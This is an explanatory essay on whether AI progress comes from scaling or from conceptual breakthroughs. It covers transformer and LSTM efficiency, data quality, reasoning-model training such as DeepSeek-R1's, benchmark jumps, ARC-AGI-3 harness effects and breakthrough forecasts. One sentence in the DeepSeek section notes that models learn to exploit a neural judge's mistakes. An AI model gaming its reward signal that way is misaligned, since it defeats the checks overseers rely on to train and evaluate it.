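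Researchers trained small transformers and changed one component at a time back to an older version, such as the function each artificial neuron applies, the method for keeping internal numbers in a stable range, the way token positions are marked, or the rule for adjusting parameters. Most of these improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the transformer itself, gives a 21.7-fold improvement in compute efficiency, but together they produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. The gains overlap because once one change has made training more stable, another that does the same has less instability left to fix.

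The group then added published estimates for three things it had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each token. This brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

The explanation they propose is that some ideas become more valuable as compute grows. Before the transformer, the usual design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The researchers trained LSTMs and modern transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

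$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = \frac{39.7}{C^{0.067}}, \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} - 1.9 = \frac{86.2}{C^{0.093}}$$

$C$ is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The transformer's exponent is larger, so its lead keeps growing. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer:

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Extra compute an LSTM needs |
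|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 15× |
| $10^{18}$ | 90× |
| $10^{20}$ | 540× |
| $10^{22}$ | 3,200× |

Changing four of the modern transformer's components back to older versions lowered the exponent only slightly, from 0.093 to 0.089, so those later improvements gave about the same benefit at every size.

At 2023 compute levels, the group accounts for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Moving from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, or 72% of the total on a log scale. Correcting the ratio of data to parameters contributed a factor of 3.7 (16%), and everything else they counted contributed a factor of 2.6 (12%).

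This is a problem for the many-small-innovations view, at least as an account of pretraining efficiency in those years. The few-breakthroughs model fits much better, because the transformer was a new design. The second-largest gain came from correcting a badly set number, as in the missing-quantity model, but it was far smaller than the gain from the transformer.

Even the transformer probably didn't cause a discontinuity when it arrived. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2017 compute levels, it was equivalent to about a 77-fold increase in compute. Compute was growing about 4.1-fold a year and measured algorithmic efficiency about 2.8-fold, so effective compute grew about 11.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 77-fold gain is a little under two years of progress, while AI Impacts requires ten years for a discontinuity. The gain may have been smaller, because the estimate compares the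 transformer with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012, not with the best alternative in 2017. Most of the transformer's benefit came later, as developers trained larger ones.

These estimates depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the largest models the conclusions cover. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even with the curve held fixed at a measured point. Years of tuning large LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The two main contributors accounted for most of the gain throughout these checks, so their large share is more certain than the total.

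### Why the split depends on the order

If an idea's value grows with compute, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. For example, using the first and last rows of the table above, suppose we go from an LSTM with $10^{16}$ FLOP to a transformer with $10^{22}$ FLOP. Compute grows a millionfold, and the transformer does as well as an LSTM with $3.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would.

If the idea comes first, it produces a 15-fold gain, which is 12% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and the later growth in compute accounts for the rest. If compute grows first, the idea produces a 3,200-fold gain, or 37% of the same total. One could average over the two orders, but the average would not describe what either a new idea or more compute would have done alone.

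A similar effect can make algorithms appear to improve without new ideas. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year, with more compute each time. Its algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, according to Gundlach and colleagues, but don't improve at all when compared with an earlier transformer. Some of the algorithmic progress in the earlier studies may therefore be the growing benefit of older ideas. Those studies assume that an idea saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, and Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this.

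*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm improves an AI only while there is enough training compute to use it. The weakest factor then limits progress, so even a brilliant idea would cause a jump in capability only if the data centres needed to use it already existed.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments couldn't measure the effect of better text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better text explains most of the gain. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the pages heavily and add text written by other models, much of it aimed at the tasks they want the new model to do well.

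In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment on this question, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they took one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with $10^{19}$ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. On a log scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the two gains combined.

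Together, the newest data and recipe reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. That is well short of the factor of 44 that multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would give. Gains overlapped similarly in the experiments with transformer components.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on model design hardly mattered. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the two-thirds figure may not hold for frontier models. Many design changes keep very large training runs from failing, which saves no compute in a small run that would have worked anyway. Careful filtering may also help small models more, because they have less room for useless text.

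Data work is also hard to classify as either ideas or scale. Collecting more web pages increases a quantity, but training a classifier to pick the useful ones is a new method, though usually a modest one. Much of this work looks like the gradual accumulation that the many-small-innovations view describes, so that view may describe commercial models better than the experiments on architecture suggest.

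### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for scale is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton finds the same pattern across seventy years of AI research, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of the subject into a program, which helps at first, but then progress slows and a more general method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes it. In chess, for example, many researchers had hoped to copy how people think about the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 did so by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two general methods that can use unlimited computing power.

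The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that people had designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object wherever it appeared in a picture, so the networks didn't have to learn this from data. He argued that people now applied their ingenuity to designing networks and preparing training data instead of writing a program's rules. Brooks also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper as it had in the past.

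The two essays conflict less than their titles suggest. Sutton argues that the ideas that last are those that gain from more compute, not that ideas are unimportant. The transformer is a measured example of such an idea. Its lead over the LSTM was moderate on small machines and enormous on large ones, as one would expect from Sutton's argument. But the same results support Brooks, because someone had to invent the transformer, and no amount of compute would have turned an LSTM into one. "The Bitter Lesson" is therefore more useful as a guide to which ideas to look for than as evidence that researchers have already found them all.

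Progress can also continue for a while without larger training runs. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which had come out about six months earlier. On the combined scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a difference about as large as the best models normally gain in a year. If capability simply followed training compute, GPT-5 would have scored lower. However, OpenAI trained GPT-5, but not GPT-4.5, to reason at length before answering, so the models differed in how they used compute as well as in how much went into training.

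### Does finding ideas take compute?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so compute may limit how quickly they find new ideas. If it does, the progress that comes from ideas also depends partly on scale.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and human thought, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is high, a laboratory with ten times as many researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing its experiments more carefully, but if it is zero, the extra researchers discover nothing more until the laboratory gets more chips.

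Their main model suggests that the two replace each other easily. In a second model, which allows for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, the elasticity is about zero. The results are opposite because the models differ in which experiments they count. Suppose a company's research compute grows fivefold in a year. It can then run five times as many small experiments. But if its largest models also need five times as much compute, it can run no more experiments at a tenth of their size than it could the year before.

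Some historical evidence supports the second model. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other innovations help only at larger scale. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, which was too weak to benefit, but it became essential for later models.

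Small experiments can mislead people, as they did with the rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. OpenAI researchers published the original rule in 2020. Later work traced their error partly to the small size of their models, and partly to mistakes in how they counted parameters and adjusted the training. The wrong ratio does little harm at the sizes they studied and much more at larger ones.

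The transformer suggests that a large experiment isn't always necessary. By the fitted curves, its advantage over the LSTM is already about sixfold at $10^{15}$ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the compute in the last row of the table. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors. Researchers can get a hint of what will happen at larger sizes by training several small models and comparing how quickly they improve. However, Gundlach's group already knew which design to test and could draw on years of other people's experience in tuning it. The inventors of a new architecture have neither advantage, and might give up on a good idea because their first version works badly.

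If frontier experiments are essential, a conceptual breakthrough is more likely to come from a company with large data centres, and probably shortly before it can be used at full scale. Progress from a few breakthroughs would then look more like smooth scaling from outside, because the arrival of ideas would partly follow the growth of compute. If small experiments are enough, a breakthrough could come from almost anywhere, with much less warning.

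It is hard to decide between these possibilities from past data, because the number of researchers and the amount of compute have grown at the same time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites staff growth at AI laboratories of roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Whitfill and Wu also had little data on research compute and wages, and they plan randomised trials to measure directly how well compute and researchers can replace each other.

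## Were reasoning models a breakthrough or a small addition?

The best recent candidate for a jump arrived on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. These results come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), where GPT-4o is the company's earlier model and o1 is a stronger version that it released in December:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
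|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a maths exam for strong US high-school students | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics | 51% | 73% | 77% |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 88% | 91% | 92% |

The gains varied by task. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's in coding, maths and data analysis, but not in some language tasks. MMLU had little room left for improvement, so it is a weaker measure of the difference between the models.

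### How the training works

OpenAI gave only an outline of its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its simplest version, R1-Zero, started from a base model, which is a language model that has finished its basic training on text but has had no further training. Each step of the new training went as follows:

1. The model receives 32 questions with answers that a program can check, and writes 16 solutions to each. Every solution consists of some reasoning followed by an answer.
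2. Simple rules score the solutions. For a maths problem, a program compares the final answer with the correct one. For a programming problem, it runs the code on test cases. A solution also earns a reward for following the required format.
3. The program compares each solution's reward with the rewards of the other 15 solutions to the same question.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that above-average solutions become more likely and below-average ones less likely, and limits how far one step can change the model.

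The comparison in the third step uses the formula

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 solutions. Suppose all of them follow the format and four are correct. Each correct solution then gets an $A$ of about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If only one is correct, it gets 3.9, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 fail, there is nothing to reinforce.

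DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempted solutions, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Its solutions also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. These solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the finished R1 in several stages that also included readable examples and ordinary writing tasks.

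At step 8,200 of training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution from about 33,000 to 66,000 tokens. Performance and solution length then both jumped even though the training method stayed the same, which looks like a small case of the missing-quantity model.

The method also requires a minimum level of ability in the base model, because it needs some successes to reinforce. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, at least one of its 16 attempts will succeed with 81% probability. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, the probability is 1.6%. A weak base model would therefore learn very little from hard problems, however well the rest of the method worked. This may be one reason the method succeeded only after years of ordinary scaling had produced better base models.

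More computation per question did not by itself match the gains from reasoning training, at least when it was spent on repeated attempts. When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts by GPT-4o, the model's AIME score rose only from 9% to 13%, while o1-preview scored 45% with one attempt. OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy improved smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, so the method gave developers new quantities to scale.

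### The size of the jump

A rise from 9% to 74% on one exam is a poor measure of how many years of progress o1 was worth. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a better one because it combines more than 50 benchmarks. In Epoch AI's 2026 table of record scores, GPT-4 has 125.8 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 and o1-preview 135.9.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 464 days after GPT-4, or 1.27 years, so the record rose by $4.18/1.27 \approx 3.3$ points a year between them. Another 84 days, or 0.23 years, passed before o1-preview. On the same trend, the record should by then have been $130.00 + 3.3 \times 0.23 \approx 130.8$. The size of the jump is therefore

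$$\frac{135.85 - 130.76}{3.3} \approx 1.5 \text{ years}$$

The answer is quite different with another trend. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which goes back to December 2021, finds that the record rose by 8.3 points a year until about April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards:

| Trend | Points a year | Expected score in September 2024 | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 130.8 | 1.5 years |
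| Epoch AI's fit before April 2024 | 8.3 | 131.9 | Nearly 6 months |
| Epoch AI's fit after April 2024 | 15.5 | 133.6 | Nearly 2 months |

The slowest trend starts with GPT-4, just after a large rise. OpenAI's best score had risen by about 7 points in the year before GPT-4's release. GPT-4 then held the record for 352 days, longer than any later model, so the trend includes this long wait but not the earlier improvement. Nobody could have known the fastest trend in September 2024, because it depends mostly on models that came out later, including o1 itself.

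The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for o1-preview runs from 132.4 to 141.8, so even with the slowest trend, the jump could be anywhere from half a year to 3.3 years. In the older data behind the trend analysis, the record before o1-preview is 132.3, set by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, rather than Claude's 130.0. The 2026 table gives that version of Gemini 127.1. With the older scores and a trend of 8.3 points a year, o1-preview was less than three weeks ahead of schedule.

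OpenAI's smaller o1-mini, released the same day, scored slightly higher than o1-preview, and using its score would add about two and a half months to the largest estimate. The full o1 scored 142.7 in December, which, measured from the June record, was 3.4 years ahead of the slowest trend and one year ahead of the middle one. None of these figures is close to AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off for a notable discontinuity.

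The length of tasks that models could complete jumped even less. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR figures listed by Epoch AI, the time horizon was 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22.2 minutes for o1-preview. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, its average rate since 2019, it would have reached about 25 minutes by o1-preview's release. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 29.6 minutes in October. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that o1-preview's largest gains were on short problems with clear answers.

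### A faster rate since 2024

A jump of a few months matters much less than a lasting change in the speed of progress. Epoch AI's two trends imply that the ECI record began to rise about 85% faster in 2024, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 210%. METR found a similar pattern in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March 2026, METR lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the 89-day figure is approximate.

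At first sight, reasoning models seem to have arrived too late to have caused the faster trend. Epoch AI's best estimate for the start of that trend is 8 April 2024, and its 90% interval ends on 19 August, more than three weeks before o1-preview was released.

But the analysis fitted two straight lines that had to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump. Suppose a record stays at 100 for a long time, jumps to 106, and then rises by 12 points a year. The later line, extended backwards, reaches 100 six months before the jump, so the fit will tend to put the change too early. Epoch AI also compared its two lines only with a single straight line, not with a curve that steepens steadily. Two lines did better than one in 90% of resampled datasets by one common test and about 80% by another, but the fit relies on only 17 record-setting models.

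There is better evidence that reasoning models were not the only cause. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3 on the ECI in October 2024, 4.3 points more than the original scored four months earlier. That is almost 13 points a year without the new kind of training.

Reasoning models could still explain much of the later growth. The best results kept improving quickly through 2025. If the method had only added a fixed amount of ability, progress should have returned to its old rate once everyone had adopted it. A new idea that gave developers a second quantity to scale would produce continued fast growth, but larger budgets and better data would have a similar effect.

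### What did the training add?

DeepSeek's models can be compared fairly directly because R1 and the ordinary version of DeepSeek-V3 were built on the same base model. In Epoch AI's table, R1 scores 139.7, which is 6.7 points higher than V3's 133.0. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only 6% to 18% more total training compute than V3. A small addition to training therefore raised the score by as much as the record used to rise in about ten months, although R1 also uses much more computation on each answer.

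Scaling alone had raised scores less relative to the compute it used. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released ten weeks after o1, used an estimated 18 times as much training compute as GPT-4. It scored 12 points higher than GPT-4 but five points lower than o1.

The size of the gain doesn't reveal whether the training taught the model anything new. Yue and colleagues argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that it mostly makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They compared what models can do with many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

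$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical test with one easy and one hard problem, the base model solves the easy one 10% of the time and the hard one 1% of the time. The trained model solves the easy one 90% of the time and never solves the hard one. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5.5%. With 256 attempts, both models almost certainly solve the easy problem, but the base model also has a 92% chance of solving the hard one, so it averages 96% and the trained model 50%.

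Yue and colleagues found this kind of narrowing in real models. As training went on, the set of problems a model could solve at all often shrank, and the base model could already generate the trained model's lines of reasoning. Six popular versions of reinforcement learning gave similar results, but distillation from a stronger model did add new reasoning patterns.

These results suggest that the base model already had the ability and that the training made it reliable. This is close to the missing-quantity model, but the gain still matters. If a job required five correct solutions in a row, the increase in R1-Zero's average AIME accuracy during training would raise the chance of getting all five right from about 0.01% to 29%. Users who can't check 256 answers to find a correct one would regard that as a new ability.

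A test with many attempts can also make a base model look better than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain Yue and colleagues' finding about the reasoning itself as easily. But a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so it could solve anything with unlimited attempts. Whether it "already" had an ability therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed.

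*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the idea of a fixed limit, arguing that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum. In 16 attempts, for example, a model that solves a hard problem one time in a million will almost never produce a success to learn from. If practice on easier problems raises that rate to one in fifty, the model has a 28% chance of at least one success, which further training can reinforce. On this view, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found resulted from the developers' choice of problems, and a better choice could avoid it.

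Another finding from 2025 supports the view that little was missing. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 worked solutions. Its AIME score rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when a program made it continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop too soon. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics. However, the solutions came from one of Google's reasoning models, so the experiment shows how easily developers can transfer the skill once a model has it, and is weaker evidence of how hard the skill was to produce first.

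### Were the parts new?

The main parts of the method were already public. Researchers had shown by 2022 that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm dated from 2017, and DeepSeek had published a simpler version in early 2024. ARC Prize, which runs a series of AI benchmarks, describes o1 as fully realising the older idea of step-by-step reasoning by using it both in training and when answering.

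Some of DeepSeek's most important choices were about what to leave out. It did not train R1-Zero on human solutions first, because it suspected they would restrict what the model could discover. It also avoided using a second neural network to judge solutions to reasoning problems, since models learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes. Instead, it used checks simple enough for any programmer to write.

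Rivals caught up quickly, even though OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. In Epoch AI's table, Google's first reasoning model appears 14 weeks after o1-preview, R1 after almost 19, and Anthropic's first after less than 24. R1 scored higher than o1-preview, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook the full o1 in March 2025, 98 days after o1's release.

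This speed is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's announcement revealed that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, which may have been the most valuable part of the secret, and rivals may already have been working on similar methods. The age of the parts is more informative, and it favours a small addition over the kind of conceptual breakthrough that the few-breakthroughs model requires. However, the test with 64 attempts suggests that raising a known quantity in GPT-4o would not have produced the same result. The closest match is the looser idea of a "missing gear", a modest design change that makes existing parts much more useful. Someone who considers the combination itself a great idea can still call it a breakthrough, but one worth months of progress, or a few years at most.

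### One model, two scores

A later case shows how much one badly configured component can hold back a finished model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it each position, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game became too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much text.

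GPT-6 Astra followed in September. On the day of its release, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results on a non-public set of games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning and summarised long histories. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

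Astra's parameters were the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference came from the harness and the settings. The few-breakthroughs model does not help explain this difference, because the features responsible were already available to any developer. The difference fits the version of the missing-quantity model in which one component is badly set. But the better harness did not make all models equally good. GPT-5.6 Sol still reached only 38.3% on the public games with much the same help.

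The two models should be compared on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. Even the gap between 7.8% and 62.7% exaggerates how far the whole field moved, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had already scored 30.2%. TNW also reports that Opus 5 went from that score to completing every level when it was run with a harness from Nvidia.

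An increase of 55 points still doesn't say how much more capable Astra is. Epoch AI converts ECI values into expected benchmark scores with S-shaped curves, on which a small gain in capability can greatly raise the score in the middle but hardly changes it near either end. A simple curve of this kind is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $x$ is ability. If $x$ rises from −2.5 to 0.5, the score goes from 8% to 62%. Another increase of the same size takes it to 97%, and a third takes it to 99.8%. Three equal gains in ability therefore add 55, 35 and 3 points. The real curve for ARC-AGI-3 may have a different shape, but it must flatten somewhere, because no score can exceed 100%.

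Astra's other results show the effect of this ceiling. With the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the other harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, and slightly lower at maximum effort (98.6%) than at high effort (99.9%). More reasoning may have stopped helping, or the games may have been too easy to reveal the benefit.

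ARC Prize considers Astra a step change in what leading models can do. It had expected AI systems to need more moves than people even after they could finish the games, but Astra used fewer than the typical human player on 96% of levels. Leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as a person once they understand it, which looks like a threshold within each game. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most other problems. TNW reports that Astra initially scored 61 on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced.

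## How many conceptual breakthroughs remain?

Reasoning models were built mostly from techniques that researchers had already published, so someone who thought in 2023 that AGI was two breakthroughs away has to decide whether o1 was one of them. The answer depends on what counts as a breakthrough, and people who estimate how many remain define the term very differently.

### Counting from the past

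The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project uses past advances in AI as its unit for estimating how many breakthroughs remain, and *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* counts three paradigms and about thirty smaller breakthroughs so far. AI research became a field in 1956, 65 years before the project proposed these figures, so a paradigm has arrived about every 22 years and a smaller breakthrough about every two. At those rates, two more breakthroughs would take over 40 years if they are paradigms and about four years if they are smaller.

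The project also uses indirect clues. It expects more breakthroughs to be necessary if each improvement is hard to make near the human level, or if the "hard paths hypothesis" is true. This hypothesis says that few environments straightforwardly select for general intelligence, so developers would have to invent the right training environment as well as the right learner. Reasoning models partly test the hypothesis. Training on problems with checkable answers greatly improved their mathematics and programming, but o1-preview's lack of an advantage on some language tasks suggests that such problems don't select for every ability.

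The transformer is another popular unit for counting breakthroughs. In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky guessed that superintelligence was zero to two breakthroughs of that size away. But the transformer's gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was equivalent to a 77-fold increase in compute at 2017 scale and a 352-fold increase at 2023 scale. Ordinary algorithmic progress would match the 77-fold gain in four years at threefold a year, or in under two years at tenfold a year. If AGI only needs a more efficient use of compute, a few years of small improvements can replace a breakthrough, so the number of breakthroughs matters only if AGI needs something that efficiency can't provide.

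It isn't clear whether the transformer was one breakthrough, two, or the last of a series. Translation systems had used attention since 2014, and "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) showed that a model could use attention without recurrence.

### What happened to the missing abilities

Another approach is to list what AI systems can't do and assume that closing each gap will take a new idea. Stuart Russell lists four gaps: understanding language and common sense, learning cumulatively, discovering hierarchies of actions, and managing one's own mental activity. A hierarchy of actions lets someone plan "fly to Rome" without first planning every muscle movement. Managing mental activity means deciding what to think about next.

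AI Impacts collected six abilities that critics said deep learning lacked. It cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for all six, so the list mostly reflects one school of thought. Common sense is on both lists, which leaves nine different items:

| Ability | Later result | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | GPT-4 scored 95% on HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, in 2023, about the same as people | Scale |
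| Hierarchical structure in language | Large models handle nested clauses well | Scale |
| Transfer to new tasks | GPT-3 picked up new tasks from a few examples in 2020 | Scale |
| Compositionality, or combining known parts in new ways | A language model solved at least 99% of a standard test in 2022 | Scale and a way of prompting |
| Symbolic rules | Models won Olympiad gold in 2025, but still made errors on long puzzles | Scale and reasoning training |
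| Causal models | Good results on familiar causes, poor ones on abstract problems | Scale, where it worked |
| Hierarchies of actions | Models finish some projects that take people days | Scale, reasoning training and agent software |
| Managing mental activity | Reasoning models check their work and change approach | Reasoning training |
| Cumulative learning | A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training | Still missing |

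In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used the compositionality test, SCAN, to teach neural networks commands such as "walk twice" and "jump", then asked them to "jump twice". The networks almost always failed. Four years later, researchers at Google gave a large language model 14 worked examples that showed how to split a long command into shorter ones. The model then solved at least 99% of the commands, compared with 16% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The new prompting method was a small conceptual advance that required no new architecture or training.

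It is harder to judge whether following symbolic rules requires a conceptual breakthrough. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time. The models failed once the stack was tall enough, even when they were given the procedure. This could mean that they can't follow a rule, but it could also result from occasional errors. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, so a system that gets 99.9% of its moves right would finish only 36% of the time. A model that writes and runs a short program can avoid the failure altogether.

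The evidence on causal reasoning is weaker. A 2023 study found that GPT-4 could tell cause from effect in 97% of a standard set of pairs, such as altitude and temperature, but also found signs that the model had memorised the set. When another group replaced familiar causes with abstract variables, language models did little better than guessing. Models may have memorised other older tests too, because test questions tend to end up in training data.

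Results on longer projects are also mixed. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. A model that can work on one problem for days must have some ability to break it into parts, though good feedback at every step may explain much of its success.

None of the eight items that AI has at least partly reached needed its own breakthrough. Scale helped with nearly all of them at once, and reasoning training helped with three. Lists of missing abilities therefore tend to overstate the number of missing ideas, though the remaining item may still need a breakthrough of its own.

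### When might the missing ideas arrive?

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, listed the major insights behind current AI, going back as far as Han-dynasty China, and built an interactive model to forecast how long the remaining ones would take. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, a forum post, quotes the model's central assumption that AI advances through "accumulating insights", and that more computing power won't be enough without them. The model thus assumes that further insights are needed, which is the main question in this debate, and estimates only how long they will take.

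Epoch AI describes the steps in an early 2023 review. The model counts discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, and fits a straight line to their number since 1945. The user then either guesses what fraction of the necessary insights people have already found or uses a Pareto distribution, which allows for a very large total. If people have found $N$ insights so far, such a distribution gives the chance that the necessary total $T$ is greater than $x$ as

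$$P(T > x) = \left(\frac{N}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ makes huge totals more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have found 100 insights and find one more each year. If $\alpha$ is 1, the chance that they will have them all is 9% after 10 years, 23% after 30 and 50% after 100. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, it is 5%, 12% and 29%. The historical data gives the rate of discovery but says nothing about $\alpha$, so the forecast depends heavily on a guess.

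Epoch AI summarises the model's output as a 4% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. Its staff gave the model a weight of only 3% among five models, and gave 50% to a compute-based forecast, which put the chance by 2050 at 47%. They also pointed out that progress could be slower than the straight line, because the easiest insights may already be gone, or faster, because growing research effort may speed up the rest.

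A more basic problem is that the model gives every insight equal weight, even though the transformer is far more valuable than the LSTM.

One can avoid guessing the size of the whole list by assuming a small number of missing ideas and asking when they will arrive. If they come at random at a rate of $r$ a year, the chance of having at least two within $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-rt}(1 + rt)$$

With one idea every four years on average, $rt$ is 1.25 over five years and the chance is about 36%. At twice the rate it is about 71%. The same method gives these chances within five years:

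| Ideas needed | One every 8 years | One every 4 years | One every 2 years | One a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 71% | 92% | 99% |
| 2 | 13% | 36% | 71% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 4% | 24% | 73% |

These figures exclude the time needed to make the ideas work, and they apply only if the ideas are found one after another. If separate teams pursue two missing ideas at the same time and each takes four years on average, the chance of having both within five years is 51%.

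At historical rates, the chance of getting the two missing ideas within five years depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough. It is 2% if they are paradigms, which have arrived about every 22 years, and 67% if they are ordinary breakthroughs, which have arrived about every two years. That difference is larger than most forecasters' disagreements about how many breakthroughs remain.

### Can AI speed up the search?

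The rate won't stay constant if AI systems do more of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham et al., September 2026) calculates how much AI must help for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips.

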